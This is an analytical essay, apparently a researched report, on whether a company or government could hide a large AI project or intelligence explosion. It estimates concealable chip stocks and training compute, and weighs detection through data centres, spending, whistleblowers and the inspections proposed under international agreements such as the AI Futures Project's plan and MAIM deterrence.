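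*Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an online essay from 2025, accepted that companies rarely had internal models much better than their public ones, but said this could change in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over most AI research and improve very quickly. A company at that stage might gain more from using its best model for research than from selling it. It might also keep the model secret for fear of theft, a government takeover or a public demand that it stop.

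Such a company would also have to pay for its chips, and the essay's guess is that an intelligence explosion would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. OpenAI raised $40 billion in March 2025, but it had a hugely popular product to show investors. The essay suggests that a secretive company could keep selling weaker models or serve a few rich customers, such as trading firms. According to the essay, a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely but plausible.

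So far, OpenAI has done the opposite, announcing an unreleased model's achievements within weeks. It has good reasons to do so while it competes for investors and staff. The essay's argument is about a time when those reasons have weakened, so the events of 2026 do not refute it.

### A covert project in 2029

A company can train a secret model in its own data centre by hiding only what the chips are doing, but a government might have to hide the chips too, especially if it had signed an agreement that limited AI development. The most detailed public estimate of how many chips it could hide comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, which published the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In the scenario, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the United States and China agree to declare their AI chips, move them to data centres that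 both can inspect, and control where all new chips go. A covert project would run on chips that China had not declared.

The group estimates, with 80 percent confidence, that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. American intelligence agencies might still strongly suspect the project. The estimate assumes that both governments do their jobs well and that China starts one year before the agreement.

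The group's median estimate of the project's size was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not counting the chance that somebody would later detect it. In the scenario, the project has only about 500,000. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, ten times as many as companies had sold by the end of 2025. The stock would have to grow about 2.2-fold each year to reach that number, which is slower than it grew in 2025.

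Berg and Ho assume a training run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40 percent utilisation. On the same assumptions, 1.5 million H100-equivalents could do

1.5 million × 10^15 × 8.64 million × 0.4 = 5.2 × 10^27 operations

This is about ten times the estimate for Grok 4.

| Hidden project | Share of 200 million | H100-equivalents | Operations in 100 days | Compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
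| Bottom of the 80 percent range | 0.1% | 200,000 | 7 × 10^26 | 1.4 times |
| In the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.5 times |
| Median before detection | 0.75% | 1.5 million | 5.2 × 10^27 | 10 times |
| Top of the 80 percent range | 1.4% | 2.8 million | 9.7 × 10^27 | 19 times |

Berg and Ho double their result because an H100 is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the covert project could train its model in 8-bit arithmetic, the number of operations in the table would also double.

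Grok 4 will be an outdated comparison for a project in 2029. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year from July 2025, the largest runs will reach 5 × 10^27 operations around the end of 2026 and 1.4 × 10^29 by the start of 2029. A covert project of the median size would then be about two years behind the trend, with a training run 1/27 the size of the largest open one. Training for a full year would narrow the gap by giving it 1.9 × 10^28 operations, which the trend reaches in late 2027.

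The comparison with the trend may understate the covert project's relative strength, because the agreement in the scenario would also slow down the open developers. If the agreement banned any model more capable than those of 2026, a covert project able to repeat a late-2026 training run every 100 days might soon have the world's best model. The danger from a given number of hidden chips therefore depends on how strictly the agreement limits everyone else.

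The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* why the group thinks there would still be time. He assumes that inspectors find 98.5 percent of all chips. This is a pessimistic case, because the missing 1.5 percent is just above the top of the group's range. The group calculates that a project with that much hardware would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, mainly because AI research needs a lot of computing for experiments. In the scenario, about 100 million H100-equivalents are used openly for AI research, 200 times as many as the covert project has altogether.

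The ten-year figure is much less certain than the number of chips, because nobody has measured how fast AI systems could improve themselves with so little hardware. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and has asked others to improve the analysis. One reader objected that an H100 may do about as many operations per second as a human brain. On that view, 1.5 million of them could run a large workforce of artificial researchers once the project had a good enough model. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously, but the size of a training run doesn't show how much useful work the same chips could do afterwards.

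Assuming more than one year of preparation would make a limited difference. If the world's stock of chips doubles every year, half of it is less than a year old when the agreement starts. A second year of preparation would let China divert chips from only another quarter of the stock, and a third year from another eighth.

The assumption that the American government would trace chips competently matters more. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 chips into China by the end of 2025, or 3.3 percent of the world's stock at the time, with a range of 1.4 to 8 percent. The bottom of that range is at the top of the AI Futures Project's. But Chinese buyers use many of these chips in ordinary data centres, so the Chinese government would have to seize them or persuade the owners to hide them. The 660,000 chips would also be only 0.3 percent of a stock of 200 million, and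 many of them may have worn out by 2029. The AI Futures Project's range is therefore reasonable if the United States stops most smuggling before the agreement, and probably too low if it doesn't.

### What a rival could see

Epoch AI considers the common comparison between AI development and the Manhattan Project misleading because a large data centre is much harder to hide. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene had about 3,000 workers in July 2025, will take about two years to build and need as much electricity as Seattle. At the efficiency of today's largest sites, 1.5 million H100-equivalents in one place would need 1.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, so Epoch AI is almost certainly right that a project of that size on a single site would be hard to hide.

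The project could divide the chips among many buildings. At 10,000 chips per building, it would need 150 sites of about 10 megawatts each, close to the smallest size that analysts think they can find in satellite images. If a rival had a 2 percent chance of finding each site, and the discoveries were independent, its chance of finding none would be 0.98^150, or about 5 percent. The discoveries would not be independent, because a good disguise might work at every site and one informant with a list could reveal them all. The project would also have trouble using the sites together, because connections between distant buildings are slower and give a training run more ways to fail.

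A hidden project might also be noticed through its spending. At the price Berg and Ho use, 1.5 million H100s would cost about $68 billion. They expect the computing power a dollar buys to rise by 30 percent each year, which would reduce the cost of the same computing power to about $31 billion after three years. Particle.news' *White House Approves $9 Billion Secret AI Compute Plan for Spy Agencies* describes a classified American request for a much smaller sum, to buy Nvidia chips and suitable data centres. If the account is right, the plan became public while it still needed Congress's approval. Particle.news only summarises other outlets' reporting, so this is weak evidence. The Chinese government would also find it easier than the American one to hide such spending, since it doesn't have to ask an independent legislature for money.

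A well-known company can avoid most of these problems by running a secret project in its own data centres. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* points out that a data centre where AI systems do research looks the same from outside as one that serves customers. A secret 100-day training run on half of Google's roughly five million H100-equivalents would use 8.6 × 10^27 operations, more than the covert project could perform with its median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents in 2029. An outsider might notice that the company had far more chips than its customers could be using, but would need to know how much computing each of its public models requires.

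Employees could still reveal the project. The essay argues that this will become less likely as AI systems replace researchers, because a company can monitor everything the systems do and erase their memories. It also argues that, after years of exaggerated claims about AI, the public would probably not believe a researcher who announced that the intelligence explosion had begun. A reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as internal messages or records of the model's work.

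Jason Ross Arnold doubts that counting hardware is enough. His *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) criticises Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the United States and China can deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. Each government would therefore have to know how far the other had got. It may attack a data centre that only serves ordinary customers if it overestimates its rival, or act too late if it underestimates it.

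Arnold's main evidence is DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek developed with much less hardware than American companies were using. Its release surprised investors and senior American officials. The hardware figures support him. DeepSeek based R1 on its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia chips. These would need about 3 megawatts, so a search for large data centres would probably have missed them. By the rule of thumb used above for GPT-3, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4.

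But DeepSeek had published a technical report on V3 in December 2024, a month before R1 appeared, which the officials could have read. It gave the number of chips, the training time and the main improvements to the algorithms. DeepSeek had also caught up with a model that OpenAI had already announced, which is easier than overtaking everyone in secret. R1 is therefore not an example of a hidden lead, though it does show that analysts who look only at hardware can misjudge a developer's efficiency.

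Others expect a hidden advance to come from a better algorithm, which leaves no physical trace. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one critic predicted that researchers would probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The researcher Steven Byrnes expects tens of thousands of groups worldwide could then build such a system. Another participant replied that about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large-scale computing. If so, a team with few chips would struggle to discover the new methods or benefit from them.

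If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year, a covert project with a training run 27 times smaller than the largest open one would need algorithms three years ahead of everyone else's to match it. Secret cryptographic methods stayed ahead for longer than that in the 1970s, but few outsiders worked on the subject then. Thousands of people now work on AI algorithms, and the known leads since 2020 have lasted months. A hidden algorithm would be more dangerous at a large company or in a national programme that already had plenty of chips, because using it would require no extra hardware that a rival could notice.

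The plan in the AI Futures Project's scenario makes almost all AI research public, so that nobody can keep a large lead in algorithms. A covert project could read the same research, and it could copy an idea much more easily than it could acquire another million chips. The plan therefore calls for developers to rely mainly on more computing power for progress. This would work only if the agreement could slow the discovery of new methods, and some critics think it would have to restrict publication to do that.

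*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expects China to notice an American advance in time if the advance takes months or years. It acknowledges that an algorithmic breakthrough could surprise China, but considers this unlikely because AI has improved fairly steadily. The short leads of recent years support that view, but they are much weaker evidence about a period in which AI systems do most of the research, because progress might then be faster and companies might publish less.

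A rival would also have to know what level of AI it was looking for. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats the difficulty of observing such thresholds as one of the first differences between competition in AI and in nuclear weapons. A nuclear test can be detected from another continent, but an AI model can pass an important threshold with no visible change outside the building. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* similarly objects that the limits a government would have to enforce under MAIM are unclear and impossible to monitor. A government that counts its rival's chips can estimate roughly how large a training run the rival could carry out, but it can't tell from the count whether the rival has done so or how well the model works.

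Inspectors inside the data centres could answer some of these questions. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify many agreements without speculative new technology, some of them with existing hardware. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's plan, report that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. They put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars and say it would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the price of each new data centre. The cost is small compared with what companies already spend on chips, but the inspectors would need both governments' permission to enter.
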